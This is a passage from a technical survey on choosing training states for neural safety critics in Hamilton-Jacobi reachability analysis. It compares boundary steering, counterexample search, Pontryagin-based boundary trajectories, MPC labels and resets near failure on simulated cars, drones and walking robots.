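Steering helped most on the control network with 40 variables. With uniform sampling, the critic correctly identified none of the safe states, even though its own policy kept 39 per cent of the starting states safe. With steering, the IoU was 0.99, and the relative error against the exact value fell from 1.77 to 0.10. MPC-guided DeepReach had an error of 0.57 and took 83 minutes to train, compared with 51 for Steer2Reach. As the number of variables increased to 500, the error grew much more slowly with steering than with uniform sampling.

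On the racing car, steering samples toward the estimated boundary was only slightly better than uniform sampling, and the difference was within the variation between runs. The paper attributes this to inaccurate simulation at high speed, which produces trajectories through states that the real dynamics would not reach. Moving stray states back into the allowed range put too many samples at its edges, while deleting them left too many near the starting states. MPC-guided DeepReach uses simulated trajectories mainly to estimate values, which is less sensitive to such errors.

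### Searching for counterexamples

A counterexample is a state that the critic classifies as safe but that fails a direct check. To pass, the state must lie outside the failure set, and some control must keep the next state inside the region that the critic classifies as safe. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) search for counterexamples in batches and train the critic on them before using a formal verifier.

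Sampling around the critic's own boundary is a good way to find violations of the second condition, which show that the critic is wrong. For d − v²/5 at 4 m/s, the true boundary is 80 cm from the critic's, but full braking takes the car out of the claimed region only if it starts within the last 4 cm. Such states make up about 0.25 per cent of the box, so a uniform search finds one in about 400 draws, compared with about one in eight in the critic's own band.

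In high-dimensional systems, counterexamples are too sparse to find by random sampling, so search methods follow the slope of the violation instead. The critic's boundary obstructs these methods. For the car, the violation grows with speed, so the search steps toward higher v. But from 3.2 m and 4 m/s, any increase in speed alone moves the state outside the claimed region, and states outside that region can't be counterexamples. An ordinary search then shortens its step, but even a smaller increase in speed leaves the region.

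Yang and colleagues propose boundary-guided backtracking, which turns the search direction towards the tangent of the boundary. In the example, the search would move along the boundary by adding 1.6 m of distance for each extra 1 m/s, adjusting this ratio as the boundary bends. It would find the worst violation in the box at 5 m/s and 5 m.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the claimed region, because calling fewer states safe is an easy way to satisfy the check. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the region disappeared. The check also doesn't detect when the region is too small. For example, the critic d − v²/3 is far too cautious, but it has no counterexamples because a fully braking car never leaves its claimed region.

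To counter the shrinkage, Yang and colleagues look for states that are outside both the claimed region and the failure set but can enter the claimed region in one step. These states must also be safe if the claimed region is valid, so an extra term in the loss trains the critic to include them. For example, the critic d − v²/3 outputs −0.03 for a car at 5.3 m and 4 m/s, and one step of full braking raises the output to +0.03. The critic would learn to include this state, and its boundary would move towards the true one.

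With these techniques, Yang and colleagues formally verified critics for all nine of their benchmark tasks. Formal verification is stronger than a statistical test because it rules out counterexamples throughout the state space that the verifier examines. However, verification time usually grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and verifying even a fairly small network with four state variables could take more than two hours.

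Jang and Xiao provide the most direct evidence that choosing training states well helps. Their critic takes the nearby obstacles as an input, so a counterexample consists of an obstacle layout, a position relative to it and a remaining time. Each search scans 4,096 random combinations, adjusts them to increase the violation, and stores the 64 worst for later batches. They count only residuals whose sign can lead the critic to label unsafe states as safe.

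On two million new combinations, the critic violated the required inequality in 0.216 per cent of cases without the search and in 0.079 per cent with it. Adding the same number of ordinary training points instead gave 0.161 per cent. More data therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the improvement, and better-chosen data for the rest. The percentages measure these violations, not how often states are wrongly classified as safe. But the comparison separates the effect of choosing better states from the effect of adding more of them, which Feng and colleagues' experiments don't do.

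The finished critic for a steered car covered 96.7 to 99.9 per cent of the true safe set in nine types of obstacle layout, with no false safe states beyond the grid's tolerance and no collisions. The grid comparison found 784 false safe points in one of the more crowded scenes. All involved obstacles larger than the range covered in training, so the search could not have found them.

### Training on the largest residual

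Since an average loss can hide large errors at rare states, another option is to change the loss. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, trains DeepReach on the largest errors instead of the average:

loss = max |V_θ(x,T) − ℓ(x)| + λ max |r(x,t)|

The first term checks the value at the final time T, and λ weights the residual. This loss is called the supremum norm.

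Hofgard proves that if this loss goes to zero and the equation has a smooth solution, the largest error in the value also goes to zero. The boundary then has to be correct too, because once the error is below some δ everywhere, the sign can only be wrong at states whose true value is within δ of zero.

Smoothness is a strong assumption, because the value function often has a kink where the best manoeuvre changes. Hofgard considers this assumption unproblematic for the test case, where one aircraft avoids another. But in a head-on encounter, turning left and turning right can be equally good, which usually creates a kink. The original DeepReach critic was also least accurate when the aircraft faced each other.

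In Hofgard's experiment, a critic had already trained for 100,000 epochs on the average residual. Training it for another 1,000 epochs on the largest residual took about five minutes and noticeably reduced its maximum error. Another 1,000 epochs on the average residual would probably have changed little after so much training, but Hofgard doesn't report that comparison. Over 10,000 epochs, training on the largest residual became slightly less stable, but the maximum error kept falling.

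The maximum in the loss covers only the states in the batch. With Hofgard's 65,000 uniform samples per update, a faulty region that fills one ten-thousandth of the space almost always contributes at least one state. A region that fills one millionth does so in about 6 per cent of updates. The loss therefore makes better use of bad states once they are sampled, but it doesn't make sampling them more likely.

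The point at which training begins to focus on large violations may also matter. Hofgard introduced this focus after long ordinary training. Jang and Xiao normally train on the ordinary equation for the first half of the schedule. When they skipped this phase and started the search after a tenth of the training, the critic missed 1.27 per cent of the true safe set instead of 0.89 per cent. That variant changed two things at once, so it is only weak evidence for starting late.

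### What carries over to recorded trajectories

These methods assume a simulator or a known model, and most of them also need to place the system in any state:

| Method | States that the designer must be able to set | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Band sampling in Feng and colleagues' solver | Every training state | A simulator that can try several actions from one state |
| Residual-based sampling | Every training state | Known dynamics |
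| Steer2Reach | Starting states | Known dynamics |
| Yang and colleagues' counterexample search | Every state searched | A model of the dynamics |
| Jang and Xiao's counterexample search | Every state and obstacle layout searched | Known dynamics |
| Hofgard's largest-residual training | Every training state | Known dynamics |

When a critic is trained on recorded trajectories, band sampling can draw transitions with predicted values near zero more often, but it can't add states that the system never visited. Errors in the critic's estimate of the boundary are also harder to correct, because a replay buffer has no samples drawn uniformly from the state space to reveal a boundary that the critic has missed.

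Recorded counterexamples are also ambiguous. If a transition leads from a positive predicted value to a negative one, the critic may be wrong, or the action may have been bad, such as letting a car coast near the boundary. The check used by Yang and colleagues tests whether any control would have kept the car in the claimed region, and a single recorded action isn't enough to determine that unless it was close to the best one.

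Steering carries over most directly. The designer can run the current fallback policy with small random changes to its actions and store the results, so the data contain nearly optimal actions and the states along each trajectory. But Steer2Reach also draws its starting states from the whole state space, which matters because a good fallback policy that always starts well inside the safe set never comes near the boundary.

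## Can boundary trajectories be computed from the dynamics?

A designer who knows the dynamics can trace much of the true boundary without the critic by running the dynamics backwards in time from states where the system just touches the edge of the failure set. In a racing experiment, training on these states helped small networks and short training runs a great deal, but helped larger networks with longer training much less.

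### The constraint boundary and the zero level set

The constraint boundary is the edge of the failure set, where the safety margin ℓ is zero. It differs from the zero level set, where the safety value V is zero. For the braking car, the constraint boundary is the wall, d = 0 at every speed, and the zero level set is d = v²/4. The two meet only where the car is stopped at the wall, and at 4 m/s they are 4 m apart.

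*On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (De Doná and Lévine, 2013) proves that the boundary of a safe set has two parts. One is the part of the constraint boundary where the system can still turn back or move along it. The other, called the barrier, lies away from the constraint boundary, as the car's parabola does. A system can cross the barrier from the safe side to the unsafe side, but it can't return without first entering the failure set.

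The barrier exists because brakes act on the car's speed, not directly on its position. A system that could choose its velocity freely could stop at the wall from any state. Its safe set would contain every state outside the failure set, so the constraint boundary and the zero level set would coincide.

For the car, sampling near the constraint boundary misses most of the zero level set. If we draw states within 10 cm of the wall at speeds up to 5 m/s, about 12 per cent fall in the boundary band (|V| < 0.1), compared with 2 per cent when we draw evenly over the whole box. But the states in the band all have speeds below 0.9 m/s. The faster samples are cars that will certainly crash, so they don't show where a car at 4 m/s has to start braking.

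### The conditions at the point of contact

A trajectory along the barrier ends by touching the constraint boundary tangentially. If the system reached the constraint boundary with any velocity into the failure set, it would have to change that velocity instantly to stay out. A system that never came near the constraint boundary would have some margin, so it would not have been on the boundary of the safe set.

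Dallas, Lew and colleagues use this property to choose training states in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. They apply Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory satisfies, to the problem of reaching the constraint boundary in the shortest time. Under the principle, each solution has a costate p, which is a vector with one entry per state variable, and a constant that weights the travel time. They prove that this constant is zero for any trajectory that touches the edge and can smoothly continue outside the failure set, so travel time drops out of the conditions.

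For dynamics of the form f(x) + g(x)u and contact at time T, the terminal conditions are

h(x_T) = 0

p_T = ∇h(x_T)

p_T · (f(x_T) + g(x_T)u_T) = 0

Here h is the safety margin, written ℓ so far. The first condition puts the system on the constraint boundary, the second makes the costate perpendicular to that boundary, and the third makes the velocity tangential to it. Before contact, the costate and the control satisfy

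dp/dt = −(∇f + ∇g u)ᵀ p

u = the allowed control that maximises p · g(x)u

The costate at an earlier time measures how much a small change in the state at that time would change the margin at contact. The control rule therefore picks the action that most raises that margin. De Doná and Lévine had already derived essentially the same conditions, with the opposite sign and a minimum instead of a maximum.

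### Tracing the car's boundary backwards

The sampling method has three steps:

1. Draw random states outside the failure set.
2. From each one, use gradient descent to find a point that satisfies the terminal conditions.
3. Integrate the state and costate backwards in time from that point, and add the states along the way to the training data.

For the braking car, the distance d changes at rate −v and the speed v at rate −u, with u between 0 and 2 m/s². The margin is h = d, so p_T = (1, 0). The first terminal condition gives d = 0 and the third gives −v = 0. Every search in step 2 therefore ends at the same state, with the car stopped at the wall.

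Let s be the time left before the car stops. The costate equation gives p = (1, −s), because an extra metre of distance adds a metre to the final margin, while an extra 1 m/s of speed takes away s metres. The control rule then maximises s × u, which means full braking at every moment before the stop. Backwards from the wall, the speed is v = 2s and the distance is

d = s² = v²/4

Two seconds before the stop, the car is 4 m away and moving at 4 m/s. The costate there is (1, −2), which is also the gradient of the true value function d − v²/4.

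One trajectory covers the car's whole boundary. But with n state variables, the terminal points usually form a set of n − 2 dimensions, and time along the trajectories adds one more dimension. Step 2 has to find points spread over the set of terminal points, but gradient descent may reach some parts of it far more often than others. The network therefore still has to interpolate between samples, as it does with band sampling.

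### The racing experiment

Dallas and colleagues tested the method on a car on an oval track with 20 m straights and turns of 12 m radius. The margin is 3 − |e|, where e is the car's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, so the constraint boundary is the track edge. A trajectory on the barrier reaches the edge with the car moving parallel to it.

The zero level set can be far from the edge. A car that follows the centreline into a turn at 13.5 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of about 15 m/s², one and a half times gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide. The car will probably cross an edge, even though it is still 3 m from either one.

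All the networks used DeepReach, with 40 per cent of their training states coming from the interior and 60 per cent from a boundary sampler. The new method took the boundary states from backward trajectories, while the baseline drew them uniformly around the track edge. Dallas and colleagues shifted the boundary samples sideways by up to 10 cm to get states on both sides of the boundary. They trained four networks for each setting, each with a different random seed.

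At 30,000 epochs, the trajectories reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 for networks with two hidden layers, but only from 0.50 to 0.45 for networks with three. The gap narrowed with longer training, as failure rates fell to about 0.08. Overlap with a reference safe set, measured by intersection over union, shows a similar pattern:

| Hidden layers | Epochs | Samples around the track edge | Samples from boundary trajectories |
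|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30,000 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A two-layer network trained for 50,000 epochs on boundary trajectories did as well as a three-layer network trained for 70,000 epochs on the edge samples. The trajectories seem to save computation more than they improve the best achievable result. Adding edge samples didn't have the same effect, since the baseline's overlap with two layers and 50,000 epochs was 0.52 with 45,000 samples and 0.51 with 60,000.

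Dallas and colleagues also report that the method is particularly useful over longer horizons. With three layers and 70,000 epochs, it reduced the failure rate from 0.35 to 0.16 at a horizon of 4.5 seconds, and from 0.47 to 0.36 at 6 seconds. Both samplers failed more often at 6 seconds, and the improvement was smaller, so these two results don't show that the benefit keeps growing with the horizon.

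No grid solution exists for this car, so the overlap figures use another DeepReach network as the reference. That network has three hidden layers and was trained for 300,000 epochs on 110,000 samples. An overlap of 0.75 means that the two networks' classifications differ on a quarter of the states that at least one of them classifies as safe, but it doesn't show which network is correct on those states.

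The choice of baseline matters more, because sampling around the track edge concentrates samples near the constraint boundary, where many fast cars heading outwards can no longer be kept on the track. The experiment is good evidence that samples near the zero level set are more useful than samples near the constraint boundary. It does not show that computing trajectories is better than sampling uniformly from the whole state space or sampling where the critic's output is near zero.

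Dallas and colleagues then used a learned critic to filter a human driver's commands in a real car. The car stayed on the track and slowed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the entrance to the turns. In one turn the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the same inputs without the filter, the car ended up off the track. The filter's calculation took about 3 milliseconds. The test did not compare this critic with one trained on edge samples, so it supports the filter as a whole rather than the sampling method.

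### Where the calculation can go wrong

The maximum principle gives necessary conditions, so a trajectory can satisfy them without lying on the boundary. For example, a car at the outer edge of a turn that is moving parallel to the edge, but too fast to follow its curve, meets all three terminal conditions. But a straight path tangent to a circle lies outside the circle everywhere else, so the car was already off the track just before the contact. The assumptions in the proof exclude such cases, and a designer can detect them by checking the margin during the backward integration. De Doná and Lévine discard candidates this way in a worked example.

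Integrating a trajectory too far back can also take it off the boundary. In the same example, one variable x₁ has to stay below a limit. It changes at rate 1 − x₂², and the control can change x₂ by at most 1 per second. x₁ rises while x₂ is between −1 and 1, so the system has to leave that range at the top or the bottom. Two backward trajectories, one for each exit, cross after one second at x₂ = 0, where both exits are equally good. Half a second further back, the trajectory that leaves at the bottom is at x₂ = 0.5, with x₁ at 1.13 below the limit. But the true boundary there is only 0.21 below the limit, because leaving at the top is quicker. The trajectory has gone deep into the safe set without any sign of an error in the integration. We expect similar crossings wherever a vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side.

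For DeepReach, such mistakes waste samples but don't train the network on wrong values, because the trajectories only determine where training evaluates the equation. If a designer instead trained the critic to output zero along every trajectory, the mistakes would produce false labels.

The method also needs an accurate model with smooth dynamics. If the brakes deliver 1.8 m/s² but the model uses 2, then at 4 m/s the computed trajectories place the boundary at 4 m, while the true boundary is at 4.44 m. Impacts, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground, break the smoothness assumption. The proof also requires the control to enter the dynamics linearly, and it covers only a single smooth constraint with no disturbances.

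Even the racing car needed some adjustment to fit these assumptions. The driver's inputs are the rates at which the steering angle and torque change, but the angle and torque also have limits. Dallas and colleagues built these limits into the dynamics, so that a variable at its limit can only stay there or move back. This introduces jumps, which they suggest smoothing. The simplest formula for the best control requires an invertible g, which is impossible with two inputs and eight state variables, so they used a software library that works under weaker conditions.

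Backward trajectories from tangential contact can also miss boundary states when the time horizon is finite. DeepReach learns a value for every horizon up to the longest, but tangential contact describes the boundary over an unlimited one. Over a one-second horizon, a car at 4 m/s is on the boundary when it is 3 m from the wall, because full braking brings it to the wall just as time runs out. It reaches the wall at 2 m/s, so the contact isn't tangential, and training needs other samples to cover the states that the backward trajectories miss.

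### Labels from model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) plans by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing the best. It can improve a reachability critic by supplying approximate values to train on. Dallas and colleagues call this approach effective but object that it requires solving optimisation problems.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) developed the version called MPC-guided DeepReach in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. To label a state, their planner simulates 100 random variations of a control sequence and records the lowest margin in each simulation. It keeps the best sequence, varies it, and repeats the process for ten rounds. The best sequence's lowest margin becomes the label. The planner also labels the later states on that sequence's trajectory, so 300 starting states yielded about 10,000 labels for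 a simple drone.

As with any rollout, these labels can easily be too low, but only simulation error can make them too high. If the best sequence found slows the car from 4 m/s at 1.9 m/s² instead of 2, the car needs 4.21 m to stop instead of 4, and the label is 0.21 too low.

Long sequences are harder to search. As training moves to longer horizons, the planner therefore searches only 0.2 seconds ahead and uses the critic for the rest:

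label = max over control sequences of min{lowest margin in the next 0.2 s, V_θ(state after 0.2 s)}

The same weak braking now lowers the label by only about 0.04. But if the critic overestimates the value after 0.2 seconds, the label can also be too high. Feng, Qiu and Bansal regenerate the labels each time training extends the horizon by 0.2 seconds. For the drone, omitting this step reduced the verified volume from 24.6 to 20.0 per cent of the state space.

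Training begins with the labels alone, then combines them with the equation's residual, and ends with a phase that gives much more weight to states that the critic calls safe and the labels call unsafe. The table shows the verified volume at an allowed failure rate of 0.1 per cent:

| System | Equation only | Labels only | Both | Training time, equation only | Training time, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
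| Vertical drone | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0.05 h | 0.1 h |
| Racing car, 7 state variables | 0% | 0% | 76% | 2.0 h | 5.0 h |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables | 71% | 43% | 94% | 1.6 h | 3.0 h |

The drone's true safe set fills 26 per cent of the space, so the combined method recovered nearly all of it. Training on labels alone did poorly, even with about 10 million labels for the drone and 15 million for the quadrotor. The equation seems to correct some of the planner's mistakes. When the racing car started at more than 6 m/s, the learned policy kept it safe for 77 per cent of starting states, compared with 69 per cent for the planner.

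The objection about computing time is only partly right. Generating the initial labels took about 2.5 minutes for the quadrotor and 10 minutes for the racing car. Most of the extra time went into training on the labels and balancing the two losses. But using too few labels can ruin the result. Reducing the racing car's starting states from 300,000 to 150,000 lowered the verified volume from 76 per cent to zero.

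Park and Tu found a larger increase in computing time in their independent comparison, *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. MPC-guided DeepReach took 306 minutes on the racing car, compared with 47 for uniform sampling without labels. Its policy kept the car safe from 82 per cent of starting states, compared with 67 per cent for uniform sampling. The MPC labels also gave it additional data, which may account for some of the improvement.

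Feng, Qiu and Bansal's method did not cover disturbances. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens et al., 2025) adds them by generating two sets of labels. For the first set, the planner searches for the best control while the critic picks the disturbance. For the second, the planner searches for the worst disturbance while the critic picks the control. If the searches work well, a poor critic makes the first set too optimistic, because it fails to pick the most dangerous disturbances, and the second too pessimistic, because it controls the system badly. Training on both should offset some of the error.

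MPC labels are now a regular part of DeepReach training. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses them for systems with six to nine variables, with 20,000 to 31,000 labels per training step alongside 65,000 states for the equation loss. But they don't remove all of DeepReach's weaknesses. According to *ConDR* (2026), MADR still penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only one sign can make unsafe states look safe. The regenerated labels also depend on the critic they are meant to correct.

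Boundary trajectories avoid that dependence, but they give no values for the rest of the state space. Feng, Qiu and Bansal uniformly sample the states they label and leave open which states would be most useful. The two methods could therefore be combined by starting some of the planner's searches from computed boundary trajectories. Since the true value there should be zero, comparing the labels with zero would also measure the planner's error where accuracy matters most.

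## What do resets to states near failure add?

Restarting a system shortly before a recorded failure yields training data from the part of the boundary that its policies reach. This requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, but not equations for the dynamics. However, failure is already unavoidable from many of the restored states, and a failed restart doesn't show whether a better policy could have prevented the failure.

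### One crash, many boundary states

The reset distribution matters most when the fallback policy is good. Suppose all episodes are equally long and 10 per cent start in the boundary band. A perfect policy stays in the band during those episodes, so about 10 per cent of its data comes from there. A poor policy soon leaves and collects much less. Resets therefore help most late in training, when ordinary episodes produce few crashes.

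The designer still has to find states in the band, and a recorded crash is a good source of them. Suppose the braking car coasts towards the wall at 4 m/s from 10 m away and crashes after 50 control steps. At k steps before the crash, it is 0.2k metres from the wall and its value is 0.2k − 4. The only recorded state in the band is the one at k = 20, where the value is zero. Restarting the car there and braking fully adds 40 transitions in the band, all with the action that shows the state to be safe.

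The same search works with many state variables because it follows a single recorded trajectory. A system that has left the safe set can't return before it fails, so a failing trajectory that began in the safe set crosses the boundary exactly once. With a reliable fallback policy, repeatedly halving the search interval would locate the crossing among 150 recorded states in about eight restarts. But this covers only the parts of the boundary that recorded failures have crossed.

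The saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot-arm policies, restores the simulator's state and the layout of the fixtures, and reconstructs the gripper controller's internal state from the preceding actions. Without the controller's state, a restart could end differently from the original episode even if the robot took the same actions.

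### Restarting a walking robot before it falls

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Loco*, used such restarts for a four-legged robot that has to cope with pushes and pulls. A walking policy yields to outside forces by an adjustable amount. A recovery policy takes over when a safety critic's output drops below a threshold. The training procedure has five steps:

1. Run the walking policy in simulation with random commands and random forces.
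2. Whenever the robot falls over or its body touches the ground, store the states from the preceding 150 control steps.
3. Use the stored states as starting states while training the recovery policy.
4. Restart the trained recovery policy from each stored state, and label the state 1 if the robot recovers and 0 if it fails.
5. Train the critic to predict the labels.

The robot's controller runs at 50 steps a second, so 150 steps last three seconds, as long as the longest push in training. Many of the stored sequences should therefore start in ordinary walking and end in the fall.

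The critic is a classifier and doesn't use a Bellman equation. For a label y and an output q between 0 and 1, its loss is

−y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

On average, this loss is lowest when q equals the share of similar states from which the recovery policy succeeds. Each label comes from a completed run, so an error at one state can't spread to earlier states through the training targets, and there is no discount bias. But the labels contain less information than safety margins would, because a robot that barely recovers gets the same label as one that was never in danger.

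The procedure also labels only the state where each run starts. In a deterministic simulator, every later state of a successful run is recoverable too, so the designer could label those states without running more simulations. These later states matter because the critic also decides when the walking policy can take over again.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full controller with two earlier learned controllers, FACET and HAC-Loco, which they reimplemented with the same disturbances. The table gives the share of simulated pushes that the robot survived:

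| Force | SAC-Loco | FACET | HAC-Loco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 N | 100% | 99.96% | 99.7% |
| 200–300 N | 99.3% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| 300–400 N | 96.6% | 72.2% | 43.6% |
| 500–600 N | 84.1% | 35.9% | 18.2% |

For forces of 300 to 600 N, the full controller survived 90.8 per cent of pushes. In two ablations, survival fell to 85.2 per cent when the recovery policy trained without restarts from the stored states, and to 68.4 per cent when a simple rule replaced the critic and switched policies whenever the body tipped faster than 1 radian per second. Below 300 N, each change lowered survival by less than half a percentage point.

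The restarts thus reduced failures under strong forces by more than a third, but this comparison tests their use in training the recovery policy, not in training the critic. The other ablation shows only that the learned critic works better than one crude rule. Testing whether states from before a fall make a better critic would require training a second critic on the same number of states from ordinary episodes, labelled in the same way.

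The stored data also leave out near misses, in which the walking policy almost fell but recovered. *FailPoint-X* removes them too, which makes sense for a benchmark of failures. But near misses would be valuable for training a critic, because many of them lie just inside the boundary.

A designer who chooses the starts by hand can also miss states that the learning policy will reach. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains recovery policies from heavily randomised states that imitate a learning policy's failures, warns of this and gives the example of a robot lying face down. It therefore recommends testing a recovery policy on states where the filter would hand over control. On a simulated two-legged walker, the success rate from such states predicted how well the recovery policy would work during task training, while the policy's score in its own training did not.

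### Some restarts are hopeless

The coasting car shows how the labels depend on the policy. The table compares restarts with full braking and with a weaker policy that brakes at only 1 m/s²:

| Steps before the crash | Distance to the wall | True value | Full braking | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 m | 6 | Stops | Stops |
| 30 | 6 m | 2 | Stops | Crashes |
| 10 | 2 m | −2 | Crashes | Crashes |

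The weaker policy needs 8 m to stop, so it crashes from every state between 4 and 8 m even though those states are safe. The labels are correct for a filter that will use this policy, and that filter should switch at 8 m. But they are misleading for a designer who wants to know which states are worth practising. Discarding every state with a failed restart would remove the states where the policy could improve. Keeping them all means that 19 of the last 50 states are ones where no policy could prevent a crash.

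Those 19 states are useless for training a policy to avoid a crash, but they are useful for training a critic, which needs examples with negative values. The best mix of starting states therefore depends on whether the designer is training the policy or the critic.

In a deterministic system, a successful restart proves that the state is safe, as the section on detecting gaps explained. The walking robot doesn't quite meet that condition because its stored observations include the current force but not how long the push will last. The robot might recover if the push ends in a tenth of a second but fall if it lasts another two seconds. One recovery therefore shows only that the robot can survive one continuation of the push.

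### Earlier curricula that grew backwards

Researchers in goal-directed learning had already faced the problem of hopeless starts. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues train a robot first from states next to its goal and then from states further away. They generate new starts by taking random actions from existing ones, and keep those from which the policy succeeds sometimes but not always. They also mix in old starts so that the policy doesn't forget them. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) explains that the minimum success rate ensures the policy has something to learn from.

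The method assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back again. The braking car violates this assumption. If the goal is to stop in front of the wall, the first start is a stopped car. A car that can only brake or coast will stay stopped, so the curriculum would never produce a start with a moving car.

*BaRC* (Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) solves this by expanding the starts backwards in time with a simplified model of the dynamics. Each stage adds the states from which the system can reach the previous stage's starts within a short time. With half-second stages, the car's first stage contains speeds up to 1 m/s, the second up to 2 m/s, and so on, always at distances of at least v²/4. Training moves to the next stage when the policy succeeds from enough of the current starts. On a simulated car and a planar quadrotor, the policy learned substantially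 faster than with random-action expansion. BaRC uses the simplified model only to choose starts and trains the policy in the full simulator, so moderate errors in the model do little harm.

*Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) later combined the two directions. It first works backwards through demonstrations, then trains from the task's normal starting states, preferring those at the edge of the policy's ability.

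States at the edge of a policy's ability lie near the boundary of the true safe set only if the policy is nearly optimal. Selecting starts by partial success also ignores states that the policy has never survived, including those that a better policy could survive. This is why So and colleagues criticise a more recent method, which scores each starting condition by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A difficult condition with no successes yet gets the same score of zero as an impossible one.

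### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method by So and colleagues, draws most of its starts from conditions that the policy is not known to survive. A starting condition can specify the initial state, the dynamics and the failure set. The method stores each condition that the policy survives at least once. Under deterministic dynamics, every stored condition is known to be survivable, even if a later policy fails there. This record lasts longer than the transitions in a replay buffer.

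A classifier then estimates which conditions are survivable. Ordinary training would treat every failure as a negative example, so the classifier would mistake the policy's weaknesses for impossible conditions. So and colleagues instead take a share α of the training examples from the store, always labelled survivable, and the rest from recent episodes, labelled by outcome. For a stored condition θ, the best-fitting classifier outputs

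q(θ) = [αp(θ) + (1 − α)s(θ)ρ(θ)] / [αp(θ) + (1 − α)ρ(θ)]

Here p(θ) is the density of the condition in the store, ρ(θ) is its density among recent starts, and s(θ) is the current policy's probability of surviving it. Suppose that α = 0.5, the two densities are equal, and the policy now survives the condition 20 per cent of the time. The output is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the method still treats the condition as solved. A classifier trained only on recent outcomes would output 0.2. If ρ(θ) is instead three times p(θ), the output falls to 0.4, and the method treats the condition as unsolved again.

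So and colleagues prove that the best-fitting classifier never marks an impossible condition as survivable, because such a condition can never be in the store or lead to a successful episode. The proof applies only to the exact solution to the fitting problem. A real network interpolates between examples, so, like a safety critic, it can still mark impossible conditions just beyond the boundary as survivable.

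Training draws its starts from three distributions:

| Distribution | Share of starts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 88% | Those that the classifier doesn't consider survivable |
| Rehearsal | 10% | Those that the policy once survived but was later predicted to fail |
| Base | 2% | The designer's original distribution |

In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot starts at different positions above two platforms, and it needs a recovery manoeuvre if it starts above the gap between them. It soon learns to stay safe on the platforms, so the classifier marks those positions as survivable and exploration stops drawing them. Eventually a third of the sampled starts are at the gap, and the robot learns to survive there. With a competing method, which prefers starts where several value networks disagree, the robot didn't learn to survive at the gap.

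Exploration is less efficient when many starting conditions are impossible to survive. In one toy task, an agent falls at a constant rate and has to steer sideways around fixed obstacles. The base distribution contains 90 per cent easy starts, 0.01 per cent hard ones and 9.99 per cent impossible ones. Once the policy has solved the easy starts, exploration draws from the other two groups, where only one start in a thousand is hard and the rest are impossible. Hard starts then make up about 0.09 per cent of all starts, which is still a small fraction but nine times their original share.

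So and colleagues report over 50 per cent more coverage of difficult conditions than the best existing method. Their measure of coverage gain includes only conditions that at least one tested method survived but that training on uniformly drawn conditions never did, so the figure doesn't mean that the safe set is 50 per cent larger. The measure also excludes conditions that every method failed, even if they are survivable. The method's nearly complete safety rates on several tasks are therefore relative to what the tested methods could do.

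The comparison is still good evidence that the choice of starts matters, because all the methods use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and differ mainly in how they choose starts. The ablations also support this. In a driving task with two other cars, removing exploration greatly reduced coverage. Removing rehearsal lost fewer difficult conditions than removing exploration did, but more easy ones, and it made training unstable on the toy task. Replacing the classifier with a density model also reduced coverage. Adding a novelty reward to uniform training helped only slightly, so it was not a substitute for seeking out unsolved conditions.

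However, the method learns a policy and a classifier over starting conditions, not a safety critic. The policy's reward is −1 for a failure and zero otherwise, so no network learns the lowest margin along a trajectory. The classifier also doesn't evaluate states the system reaches later in an episode.

The same starts could supply data for a critic, but they would not be concentrated at the boundary. If the braking car's policy and classifier were both perfect, exploration would draw evenly from the unsafe region. About 4 per cent of all starts would then be exploration starts within the boundary band, all on the unsafe side, compared with 2 per cent in the band under uniform sampling. Rehearsal could add states on the safe side, but a designer training a critic would probably also want to restrict exploration to states near the classifier's boundary.

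### When the system cannot restart near failure

A physical robot can't be reset to half a second before a fall, but a person can drive it into a state near failure. For *SEVI* (2026), operators recorded 200 recoveries near failure on real hardware by remote control, and 150 for each simulated task. *SEVI* then trained a recovery policy on these recordings. All the variants with a recovery policy used the same recordings, so the experiments don't measure how much the near-failure data helped.

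Another option is to avoid states the robot can't get back from. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) trains a critic to estimate the discounted probability that a recovery policy can return the system to its starting states. A shield overrides the task policy when the estimate is too low. But the method uses known failures to set the shield's threshold, so it still needs failure data.

Backup control barrier functions can avoid real failures altogether if the dynamics are known. The designer begins with one or more backup sets, small regions where a known backup policy can keep the system safe for ever. At any other state x, the filter simulates a backup policy for T seconds and computes

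H(x) = min{lowest margin during the T seconds, b(x_T)}

Here b is positive inside the backup set and negative outside it. If H(x) ≥ 0, the system can reach the backup set without failing, so x is safe. With several backup policies, the filter uses the highest H. Adding a policy can therefore enlarge the known safe set but never shrink it.

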